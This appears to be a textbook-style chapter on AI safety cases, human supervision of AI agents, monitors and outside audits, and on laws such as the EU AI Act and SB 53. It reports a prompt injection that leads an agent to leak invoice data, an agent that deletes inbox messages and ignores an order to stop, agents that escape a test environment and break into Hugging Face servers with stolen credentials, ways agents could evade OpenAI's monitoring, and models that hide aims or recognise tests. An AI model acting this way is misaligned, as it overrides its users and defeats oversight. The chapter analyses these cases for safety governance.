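A tool that often fails can still be useful if it fails in different cases from the other tools. Henry quotes Neel Nanda making this argument for inspecting a model's internals as one layer of defence among several. In the example of two models with the same record, suppose a probe catches half of all concealed aims and never raises a false alarm. If it found nothing, the probability of a concealed aim would fall from 1.1% to about 0.6%. But a developer can learn that a probe catches half only by testing it on models with known hidden aims, and those models may differ from the one being assessed. Outside checkers usually cannot run such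 probes because they lack access to the model's activations, which is part of what Seth and Sankarapu call the audit gap.

### Putting the evidence together in a safety case

No single test or tool settles whether a system is safe enough to release. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It divides that claim into smaller claims and gives evidence for each.

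Suppose a pharmacy chain wants an AI model to draft answers to customers' questions about doses. A pharmacist reads each draft before sending it, and the chain sends 200 answers a day. The main claim is that fewer than one wrong dose a year will reach a customer.

| Smaller claim | Evidence | Doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 3 in 10,000 drafts contain a wrong dose | The model answered 10,000 past questions without a wrong dose | New questions may differ, and the supplier may update the model |
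| Pharmacists miss fewer than 1 in 100 wrong doses | Managers planted 300 wrong doses, and pharmacists caught them all | Pharmacists who expect a test may read more carefully |
| Pharmacists catch the model's own mistakes as often as planted ones | None | A question that misleads the model may also mislead a pharmacist |

The chain sends 73,000 answers a year. If 3 in 10,000 drafts contain a wrong dose, about 22 drafts a year are wrong. If pharmacists miss 1 in 100 of these, about 0.22 wrong doses reach a customer each year, or roughly one every four and a half years. The main claim therefore seems to hold.

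The last row of the table is the weak point. Littlewood and Strigini report that when separate teams write programs for the same task, the programs fail together more often than they would by chance, because some inputs are hard for everyone. If pharmacists caught only 80% of the model's real mistakes, more than four wrong doses a year would reach customers. The managers could reduce this doubt by planting mistakes that an older model actually made.

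Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) applies the same kind of structure to the much harder question of whether the company's own models might cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims that nobody intended. Its main argument has eight claims. One is that the models are unlikely to be concealing strong abilities, and another is that they are very unlikely to have a severe hidden misalignment that affects their behaviour everywhere. Later claims concern how far Anthropic's safeguards would limit the harm if such a misalignment did exist. The report also lists ways the argument could be wrong, including that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

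Anthropic gives four arguments that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely. They draw on its experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, the training these models received, and tests of the finished models. Anthropic judges such misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely" based on each argument alone, and "very unlikely" based on all four together.

In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini complained that people usually combine different sources of evidence informally and often unconvincingly. Several arguments are much stronger than one only if they would not all fail for the same reason. For example, if models can conceal an aim from tests, the results for earlier and new models may both be misleading.

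The argument from experience is also weaker than it sounds. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a method has succeeded n times out of n, and we know nothing else about it, the chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten good models, the chance that the next will be bad is one in twelve. Anthropic knows other things about its models, but it cannot be certain that all the earlier ones were free of hidden aims.

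A further criticism is that people who write a safety case usually want the system approved. In 2006 a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. An official inquiry found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the key dangers, partly because the people involved assumed that an aircraft which had flown for 30 years was safe anyway. AI developers have at least as strong a motive to reach a favourable conclusion. Anthropic's report includes Claude's review of the assessment, but that adds little independent support when the question is whether Claude can be trusted.

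Defenders of safety cases can reply that a developer who wants to release a model will find reasons to do so in any format, and that numbered claims are easier to attack than a general assurance. In *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) propose placing independent evaluators inside a developer to test its claims one at a time. These claims would include that the monitors watching the company's own AI agents cover every internal use and would detect an agent running without permission. Their organisation, Apollo Research, has announced a pilot with OpenAI.

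Evidence can also go out of date while the claims stay the same. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that several of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening. Each time a model changes, any safety case that relies on monitors to catch its misbehavior needs new evidence that the monitors can do so.

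## Human supervision of a running system

The pharmacist in the last example can stop a wrong dose because she reads each draft before the customer does. A safety case often depends on someone in her position to catch what the tests missed. Laws and company policies usually call this "human oversight", but they use the phrase for two different jobs.

### Control and oversight

*Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) distinguishes control from oversight and uses "supervision" for both together. Control aims to prevent failures before or during an action. It includes limits engineers build into a system and people who can refuse or halt an action. Oversight is review after the event, or the work of managers and regulators who set policy for the system. It detects failures, gets them corrected and gives people reasons to avoid future ones.

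Suppose an AI system that pays a company's suppliers receives a forged invoice for £40,000 and pays it within a second. A clerk who had to approve each payment before it was sent would have control. An accountant who reads the payment log a week later has oversight. She may spot the forgery, and the bank may be able to reverse the payment, but she can't prevent it. In either case, the company could tell a regulator that a human oversees its payments.

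The accountant can still do things that the clerk cannot. The clerk sees one invoice at a time and may never notice that a supplier's prices have crept up all year, but the accountant can see this in the log. She can also have the system changed so that it never pays into a new bank account before someone has phoned the supplier. This rule is a form of control, and Manheim and Homewood point out that oversight can prevent failures only by leading to control.

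A change in how people use a system can remove human control without anyone intending it. If a self-driving car relies on a passenger to take over in heavy rain, nobody can do so once a family uses it to send the children to school alone. Manheim and Homewood therefore want companies to write down which risk each kind of supervision addresses, what assumptions it depends on, how it could fail and when someone will review it.

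### What a supervisor needs

To stop a bad action, a person needs information, understanding, time, the authority to stop it, and confidence that using this authority will not be held against them.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the person approving an action lacks important information. A user asks an AI agent to reconcile some invoices and send the auditor only the summary totals. Instructions planted in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice data into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so a person who sees only this request has no reason to refuse.

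A supervisor who does not understand a system well enough can see a fault and not recognize it. When an AI system changes part of a large program, even the program's developers often do not know what else the change will affect. Manheim and Homewood note that a second reviewer can make up for the first one's carelessness, but not for a lack of knowledge that both share. Understanding also fades without practice. Bainbridge observed in 1983 that the more an automated system does, the less practice its operators get, so they are least prepared to take over when it fails. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies this observation to AI agents.

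Some machines, such as a car's fuel injector, act too fast for anyone to intervene, so engineers set their limits in advance. AI agents are slower, but they produce plans, commands and explanations faster than people can read them. Supervisors can make the agent wait while they read, which loses much of the benefit of using it, or they can approve its output without reading it.

A supervisor's authority has to include a working means of stopping the system. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to. Yan points out that a limit stated in plain language is not necessarily enforced.

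Finally, people may not use a stop button if using it causes them trouble. A clerk who holds up a genuine payment will face an angry supplier, while one who approves everything will rarely have problems until a forgery gets through, and may then be blamed. If managers measure only how many payments go out on time, the clerk will learn to approve them.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act makes some of these needs legal requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those employers use to screen job applicants. In the summary by Mitchell and colleagues, the people overseeing such a system must be able to monitor it for anomalies, intervene, and interpret, override or reverse its outputs. They must also stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output even when it is wrong.

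The Act is less clear about what counts as successful oversight. Manheim and Homewood criticize it for treating oversight as effective without giving evidence or clearly defining what it requires. In the payment example, the power to intervene seems to describe the clerk's role and the power to reverse the accountant's, but the Act doesn't specify what share of errors either should catch. Mitchell and colleagues add that governance frameworks list what overseers must be able to do but contain little about whether people can realistically do it at each decision.

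Technical standards are supposed to fill in such details, but they are late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the European Commission requested standards for high-risk systems in May 2023. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still working on the rest.

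Partly because of this delay, the EU amended the Act in 2026 and postponed the rules for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, which include recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. No company therefore has to comply with Article 14 yet. Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, calls the amendments "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*. Someone who thinks the Act demands too little could make the same criticism, since postponing the rules does not settle what an overseer has to achieve.

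### Whether people catch the machine's errors

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) reviews 41 laws, bills and guidance documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, a restriction an agency can avoid by having someone sign each decision. Another 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human involvement. The last two groups assume that officials can tell when an algorithm is wrong.

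Green finds that most research contradicts this assumption. Police in London who used live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges often overrode risk scores, frequently to detain people whom the algorithm would have released. Giving people explanations sometimes made them trust wrong recommendations more, and training reduced automation bias without eliminating it. Green also cites a more encouraging study, in which child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's errors.

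Most of this research concerns people who receive a single score or recommendation. More recent experiments ask people to supervise AI agents. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test of the company's programming agent, Claude Code, which used to ask users to approve its commands by default. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when the command appeared early in a session, compared with about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more other requests.

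Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing human approval with an automated check, so it had an interest in the result. The testers were also not working on their own projects, so they had little to lose. But real users approve 97% of such requests. Most of the requests are probably harmless, though *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference.

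Checking finished work is also difficult. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 programmers six tasks each to complete with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed an automatic check in two, and passed the check but contained a hidden defect in two. The researchers had told participants that the check covered only basic functions. Participants readily noticed the visible failures, but fixed the hidden defect in only 28 of 71 tasks (39%). In 79% of the cases where they missed it, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

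Skill made a difference. Beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Feedback may have helped too. After three tasks, participants learned how their solutions had done, and the share of hidden defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. Practice could explain some of this improvement.

Yan tested 113 people who did not work in software. Each supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these seven. Another group, who first set standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, blocked only about 40% but felt similarly in control. They had mostly chosen the rule "ask me", and then approved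 the actions when the agent asked.

Some of these approvals may not have been mistakes. Of the people who reviewed every action, 88% let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, a step the task did not include but many travellers would welcome. Excluding that call, their approval rate for unrequested actions falls from 40% to 32%.

Hossain and colleagues studied whether better information helps. They divided 80 volunteers into four groups of 20 and showed each group a different kind of approval request. Each volunteer judged six harmless actions and six that broke the user's instructions, including some like the report.csv example.

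| What the reviewer saw | Forbidden actions approved | Harmless actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The details, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show what the action would bring about | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

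Adding information to the display cut the share of forbidden actions that reviewers approved from 55.0% to 32.5%, but reviewers took more than twice as long. The share was lower still, at 24.2%, when the same facts were rearranged, though that further difference could be due to chance.

The testers in Anthropic's study may have done so much worse partly because bad actions were rarer, though the experiments also differ in many other ways. Half of the actions in Hossain's study and more than a third of those in Yan's were bad, so participants had good reason to stay suspicious. Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command among dozens of ordinary ones. Harmful requests are usually rare for real supervisors too, because a company would not keep using an agent if half of its requests were harmful.

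### Whether a weak check is worse than none

Green argues that an ineffective human check can do harm by making a bad system look acceptable. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court worried about errors and bias in COMPAS, a score that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, but let judges use it in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence, reasoning that the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that the score is useless if it never changes a sentence. If it does change sentences, the court needed evidence that judges could recognise the score's errors, and it had very little.

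The same reasoning lets an agency promote an algorithm while denying responsibility for it. Austria's employment service promotes the objectivity and precision of a system that helps decide what support job seekers get, but calls it a "second opinion" when people criticise it. Green would require agencies to justify an algorithm in writing before adopting it, with evidence that any human check works, and to obtain public approval.

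Green's argument is strong against untested human checks, but some supervision works. It is most likely to work when the task is slow enough to follow, someone can check the result, and there is still time to stop. The pharmacist can look up a dose and take as long as she needs. Pilots may use automatic guidance only within set limits of altitude, speed and weather, and they keep watch while it runs. Manheim and Homewood are hopeful about limited, well-understood systems of this kind, although they note that tiredness and miscommunication still cause failures. They warn against relying on supervision for many of the more autonomous systems that companies propose to build.

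The experiments also suggest that giving supervisors more time could help. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Some of the extra time may have gone into repairing the code, but a supervisor who has to hurry is unlikely to do well. It may also help to give supervisors fewer and more important decisions. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes but only 3% of its requests to carry out individual actions. Many who rejected a plan may have wanted a different one, but they were evidently paying attention. The developers interviewed in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, 2026) already do some of their supervision beforehand, by setting limits and planning the work with the agent.

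A company can also measure how well its supervision works. Manheim and Homewood suggest multiplying three rates:

coverage × detection × remediation

Suppose the clerk looks at 90% of payments, recognises 40% of the forged invoices among them, and stops 80% of those she recognises. She then prevents 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.8, or about 29%, of the fraudulent payments. Detection is her weakest step, so a faster stop button would help little. The company could plant forged invoices among the real ones and tell her afterwards which she missed. If it published the results, a regulator would know how far to rely on the human check.

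### Using AI to watch AI

An AI monitor can keep up with an AI agent and does not get tired. In Anthropic's experiment, the automated check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, regardless of session length. Human testers refused only six commands that the check let through, so the two together would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937. A person who reviewed only the doubtful cases might catch more.

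But nobody has verified the monitor either, because it is usually another trained model. Anthropic's check missed 12% of Apollo Research's attacks at first and 7% after Anthropic improved it. The attacks were artificial, so these figures do not show how often the check fails in ordinary use. Anthropic acknowledges that the check does not eliminate risk and still recommends human review of high-stakes changes. A monitor and an agent with similar training may also have the same blind spots. A second monitor could watch the first, but somebody would then have to establish that the second one works.

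Simpler monitors are easier to verify. A rule that blocks every payment above £10,000 takes a few lines of code, and engineers could prove that it does so. It would have stopped the £40,000 payment, but it cannot distinguish a forged invoice for £9,000 from a genuine one. A monitor that could would need more judgement, which would make it harder to verify.

A monitor that refers doubtful cases to a person also depends on that person's answer. In a third group in Yan's experiment, an AI reviewer allowed some actions automatically and sent the rest to the user. It sent all seven actions that went beyond the user's request, and users approved 46% of them. Mitchell and colleagues warn that developers who train agents on people's approvals may reinforce behaviour that a more attentive supervisor would have stopped.

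## Outside oversight of developers

Manheim and Homewood want companies to measure how well their supervision works. But a company that publishes good results may have measured poorly or left out the bad ones, so someone outside the company has to be able to check.

An outside overseer needs access, competence, independence and power, just as a restaurant hygiene inspector does. An inspector who may only order from the menu never sees the kitchen, and one without competence won't notice that the fridge is too warm. If the restaurant pays her and can replace her, she has a reason to overlook the fridge. And unless she has the power to close the kitchen, the owner can ignore her report.

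### What each level of access shows

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) distinguishes four kinds of access to an AI system. The table's last column gives examples of what an inspector could learn from each.

| Access | What the inspector can use | What she can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Her own prompts and the system's outputs | Whether the model can do a task, and how often it fails on prompts like hers |
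| Grey-box | Some internal data too, such as activations or the probability of each possible next word | How close the model came to giving a different answer |
| White-box | All the weights, with freedom to retrain the model | Whether safety training is hiding a dangerous ability |
| Outside-the-box | Records of how the developer built, tested and runs the model | Whether the developer did what it claims |

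Suppose a developer says that its chatbot will not explain how to grow a dangerous bacterium. An inspector with black-box access asks 3,000 times in different words, and the chatbot always refuses. By the 3/n rule, it probably answers fewer than 1 in 1,000 questions like hers. With grey-box access, she can also see the probability that a reply begins with "Certainly" instead of a refusal. If that probability is 1 in 50,000, she has found a possible weakness that 3,000 questions would probably miss.

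An inspector with white-box access can retrain a copy of the chatbot to stop refusing requests. If the copy then gives correct instructions, the original already had the knowledge, and anyone who stole the weights could extract it. If the copy's answers are still nonsense after a serious effort, the model probably lacks the ability. The developer's records might show, for example, that the developer trained the chatbot on the inspector's questions.

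Even an inspector who has everything listed in the table cannot prove that a large model is safe, because formal verification is infeasible even with the weights. But she can rule out many more ways she could be wrong than an inspector with less access can.

Developers have good reasons not to hand over model weights, which a thief or a rival could copy. Casper and colleagues describe a compromise called de facto white-box access, in which an inspector can run any analysis on the model but cannot copy it. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) warns that overly broad access can harm a company's competitive position or help attackers, and treats black-box access as the necessary minimum. An auditor with black-box access can test the actual system, repeat a query as often as they like, and use the same methods on any kind of model.

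The results of such audits may not match how the system behaves in practice, although the same paper says they are guaranteed to. A model that recognises an audit may behave differently during it, and the developer may give auditors a different version from the one its customers use.

After an accident, outside investigators often have the least access of anyone. According to *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a regulator typically has only black-box access and needs the company's cooperation to get more. A business that rents the model may have better evidence because it keeps logs of the prompts and the AI agent's actions.

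### The audit gap

Seth and Sankarapu ask whether governments assume that outside evaluators have more access than they actually do. For each law or guideline, they estimate the level of access needed to produce the evidence it accepts. The audit gap is the difference between that level and the highest level that evaluators such as AISI, Apollo Research and METR routinely had under voluntary agreements in 2024 and 2025.

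The coding covers 21 instruments: 17 laws, codes and guidelines from 13 jurisdictions, and four others for comparison. A green rating means outsiders can already check what the instrument assumes. Amber means they could do so with deeper access under contract and tight security. Red means they would need access that nobody yet provides at scale.

Five of the seven main cases are amber: Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, South Korea's AI Basic Act, India's guidelines, the Council of Europe's AI convention and a 2019 recommendation by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. California's SB 53 is red. Singapore's AI Verify, a set of tests and a questionnaire, is partly green because it focuses on things tests can measure, such as bias. None of the seven consistently matches the access outside checkers have.

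Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge that this coding rests on their own judgement. They checked only four of the 21 rows against the legal texts and relied on secondary sources for the rest. The colours depend on more than the access levels. Article 55, South Korea's act and SB 53 share the access code for outputs plus documents, yet only SB 53 is red. Seth and Sankarapu explain that SB 53 is red because it presumes things that outputs and documents cannot establish, such as the absence of hidden aims.

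SB 53 is open to interpretation. It requires developers to assess catastrophic risks and publish how they do it, but it does not require them to prove that a model has no hidden aim. Seth and Sankarapu, who checked SB 53 as one of four texts, write that it has no civil penalties, but it allows fines of up to $1 million per violation.

They concede that many laws may be meant to require a documented process rather than a verified result. If so, compliance is possible, but the danger is that people will misinterpret it. A minister who hears that a developer has met every requirement of Article 55 may conclude that its model is safe, when the developer has only shown that it looked for dangers in an approved way.

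As part of their remedy, Seth and Sankarapu want legislators to reword laws so that they state what behavioural tests can establish. The laws would also set different standards of evidence for claims that a model has a certain ability and claims that it has no hidden aim. These changes would take few resources and make the minister's mistake less likely.

They also want developers to give evaluators evidence from inside the model, at first voluntarily. To support a claim that a model reliably refuses to help make biological weapons, for example, a developer would supply three things:

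- a probe that detects such requests in the model's activations
- an experiment that identifies which internal components the refusals depend on
- a comparison showing that these appeared during safety training

An evaluator would rerun the analyses in a sealed computing environment and compare the results with minimum scores that an independent body had set beforehand. The evaluator would publish the outcome even if the rerun failed.

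Setting thresholds independently and publishing failures are good rules for any audit. However, the evaluator would be rerunning the developer's own code, so a successful rerun would show that the developer had reported its numbers correctly, but not that the probe measures what it is named for. Seth and Sankarapu estimate that the probes and smaller experiments are practical today for models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, but that the full set is still impractical for the largest models. A developer with something to hide could also decline to take part.

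Seth and Sankarapu propose that if the pilots fail, legislators should ask developers to support narrower claims. This fallback may be the most useful part of the proposal because it does not depend on any new technique.

### Three weeks inside OpenAI

Without solving the problem of hidden aims, outsiders can still answer some safety questions, such as whether a company monitors its own AI agents as thoroughly as it thinks. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, one employee each from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested the system that OpenAI uses to detect misbehaviour by agents inside the company. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) reports that the pair could read OpenAI's internal code, its documentation and the monitors' instructions, and interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers.

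According to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026), METR found several ways agents could have avoided monitoring, and estimated that only about 75% to 94% of the internal traffic from OpenAI's more powerful models was eligible for it. An inspector who could only send prompts to a model could not have produced this estimate.

OpenAI says it has since fixed every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but METR has not evaluated this. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a layered system in which probes first read a model's activations, a second model reviews what agents do, automated investigators follow up, and people respond. The company now monitors every evaluation of models at least as capable as its GPT-6 Astra, and every run that trains them by reinforcement learning, which rewards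 a model for success at a task. Rein and Kaufman's findings concern the system as it stood on 21 July, so they do not show how well the new one works.

The reviewers were clearly competent and had unusually deep access. They did not work for OpenAI, but OpenAI decided whether to give them access, and they could not require it to change anything. OpenAI made changes anyway, which suggests that a good report can be effective without legal force. But a company may be less willing to act when a finding would delay a product rather than help fix bugs.

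At OpenAI's request, METR had already investigated a more serious incident. In July, OpenAI revealed that a group of its agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. METR planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices and could return twice because the company invited it back. The data it received had limitations.

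An outside reviewer also depends on employees who will answer questions frankly. News broke in early October that OpenAI had dismissed three safety employees, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation, and Balesni had also worked on it (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

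OpenAI says an investigation found that the three safety researchers it fired had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct but has not given the specific reasons. In a statement quoted in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026), the company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

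The researchers dispute this. Korbak says OpenAI told him verbally, not in writing, that it fired him for how he had communicated with METR. He says talking to METR was his job. Wang says the company accused her of accessing an executive's email. By her account, OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting, and she had asked IT to remove it. Balesni believes the company fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. In a joint letter, the three deny leaking concerns about the monitoring of Astra to the press. They fear that OpenAI may use their dismissal to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors much less access.

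The public evidence does not settle who is right. A company must be able to discipline staff who mishandle secrets, and talking to an auditor cannot excuse every breach. But if employees think that speaking frankly to an auditor could get them fired, auditors will learn less, even if the employees are mistaken. The company and the auditor could reduce this problem by agreeing in writing in advance what staff may disclose, and by naming someone outside the company to settle disputes.

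### What laws ask for instead of proof

A company can withdraw voluntary access at any time, so several governments have written laws about the most capable models. The table compares four of these laws and a Californian bill that failed.

| Law | Who judges safety | Main evidence | Main sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 (enforceable since August 2026) | The developer, whose model the EU's AI Office may evaluate | Tests of the model, risk assessments, incident reports | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and limits on sale |
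| California, SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | The developer, with a yearly outside audit of compliance | A safety plan, test results, the auditor's report | Penalties linked to the cost of training, and court orders |
| California, SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | The developer | A published safety framework, risk reports, incident reports | Fines of up to $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act (due to take effect in January 2027) | The developer, with a new state office to monitor it | A published safety framework, incident reports | Fines of up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |
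| South Korea, AI Basic Act (in force since January 2026) | The developer, which reports to the science ministry | Risk assessments and a system for managing risk | Orders to correct violations, and fines of up to 30 million won (about $20,000) |

All five leave the first judgement to the developer, and none makes it wait for a regulator's approval before releasing a model.

Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act (*Article 55*, artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires developers to test their models, including with simulated attacks, to assess and reduce "systemic risks", to report serious incidents and to keep their models secure. It does not require outside testing. Recital 114, in the Act's preamble (*Recital 114*, European Commission), allows the testing to be internal or external.

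Developers who sign a code of practice can use it to show that they comply with Article 55, while others have to satisfy the Commission in some other way. The code goes further by requiring signatories to have qualified independent evaluators assess their models, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). Signatories must also give those evaluators adequate access, which can include activations and versions of the model with the fewest safeguards.

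The developer can skip the outside assessment in two cases. The first is when the model is already proven to be comparably safe to another, which is hard to establish for a model whose abilities are new. The second is when the developer cannot find suitable evaluators after reasonable efforts. This exception could matter even more, because few people are qualified to do this work.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has had the power to evaluate models itself if the developer's documents are insufficient or there is a systemic risk to investigate. The office can appoint independent experts and request access to a model, including its source code, according to the European Commission's *Article 92* page. MLex's *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models* reports that draft procedural rules would also let the office inspect weights and the computers that run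 the model. In theory, this access would close much of the audit gap. The office can also order a developer to reduce a risk and, in extreme cases, restrict or withdraw a model.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to developers on 24 August, with extra questions for those that Article 55 covers, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It has also opened a channel for whistleblowers. This could help in cases like the OpenAI dismissals, because employees would no longer have to rely on an auditor chosen by their company.

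Staffing is a weakness. The evaluation unit has 36 people, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, cites a recommendation of at least 160 staff by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models. The office also has to find out when something goes wrong. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company's blog post, according to 高 (2026), in the Chinese business news service Yicai's article *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*.

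California's SB 1047 would have required developers of very expensive models to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hire an outside auditor every year. It would also have forbidden them to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He objected that it singled out the largest models, regardless of how people used them, and could give the public a false sense of security.

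A year later, Newsom signed SB 53, which relies mainly on disclosure. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, and must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law also protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks. It drops the outside audit and the shutdown requirement. Seth and Sankarapu say that SB 53 kept the claims about catastrophic risk but dropped the "teeth". The law does still allow fines, but a developer that publishes a poor framework and follows it faithfully is unlikely to be fined.

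New York's RAISE Act was also weakened before it became law. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million for repeat violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on amendments that removed the ban, reduced the fines and brought the law close to SB 53. But the law requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours, and it creates an office in the state's financial regulator that gives New York some expertise of its own.

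The federal government has tried to limit state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ban on state regulation of AI. But in December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and asked his advisers to draft legislation that would override many of them. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so Congress or the courts would have to override it. If Congress overrode the state laws without replacing them, American developers would lose their main legal duty to tell a government about safety incidents.

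**South Korea.** The AI Basic Act requires developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing power to identify and reduce risks throughout a model's life, and to send the results to the science ministry. The ministry can investigate companies and order them to stop or correct violations. The government has promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing fines. Even then, the maximum fine would be trivial for a large AI company, so enforcement will depend mostly on the ministry's orders and bad publicity.

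### What aviation and medicine do differently

Medicines regulators also approve products that nobody can prove safe. In the United States, a company cannot sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has reviewed its trials. The FDA gets much deeper access than most AI evaluators do. Its reviewers receive data on individual patients and can redo the company's analysis, and its inspectors visit trial sites.

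When the FDA reviews a drug for a particular disease, it weighs the known benefits against the known and possible risks. It does not ask for proof that the drug is harmless, since even a large trial can miss a rare side effect. Once the drug is on sale, the FDA collects reports of side effects.

A regulator's power to delay approval prevented great harm in the case of thalidomide. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, a new reviewer at the FDA, received an application for the drug, a sedative already on sale in Europe. She did not know that it caused birth defects, but she thought the safety evidence was poor and kept asking for more. The company still had no approval when doctors abroad linked the drug to severe malformations in thousands of babies. Kelsey could not have stopped it if she had first needed to show that it was dangerous.

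Aviation regulators face a problem closer to the one AI poses, because testing cannot establish the very low failure rates they want from flight software. They look instead at how the manufacturer wrote and checked the program. For the most critical software, engineers must trace the code back to written requirements and run tests that exercise every decision in it. This gives regulators something definite to inspect, though it does not prove the software correct.

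AI developers cannot simply copy either system. A neural network has no hand-written decisions for an engineer to trace, and unlike a drug, it may recognise when it is being tested and may change after approval. Seth and Sankarapu add that the failures of aircraft and medical devices are comparatively well understood, and that physics and chemistry limit what can happen. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, OpenAI says that structured safety documents should be compulsory before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement learning run, but that it is hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

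These differences make approval harder to do well, but they do not show that AI needs it less. A regulator could still have Kelsey's power to delay a product while asking for better evidence. This would delay useful products too, and if the regulator never learns which evidence to ask for, the delays may bring no benefit.

A regulator needs to understand a product independently of its manufacturer, as well as have power over it. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has too few engineers to check every part of an airliner, so it lets some of the manufacturer's employees certify parts on its behalf. This is sensible up to a point. These employees often know the aircraft better than anyone in the government, and flying became much safer over the decades in which the FAA relied on them.

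Boeing's 737 MAX showed how the arrangement can fail. Its MCAS software could push the aircraft's nose down automatically. During development, Boeing made MCAS much more powerful and let it rely on a single sensor. Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, but its safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond correctly within seconds if the software misfired. False sensor readings triggered MCAS on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

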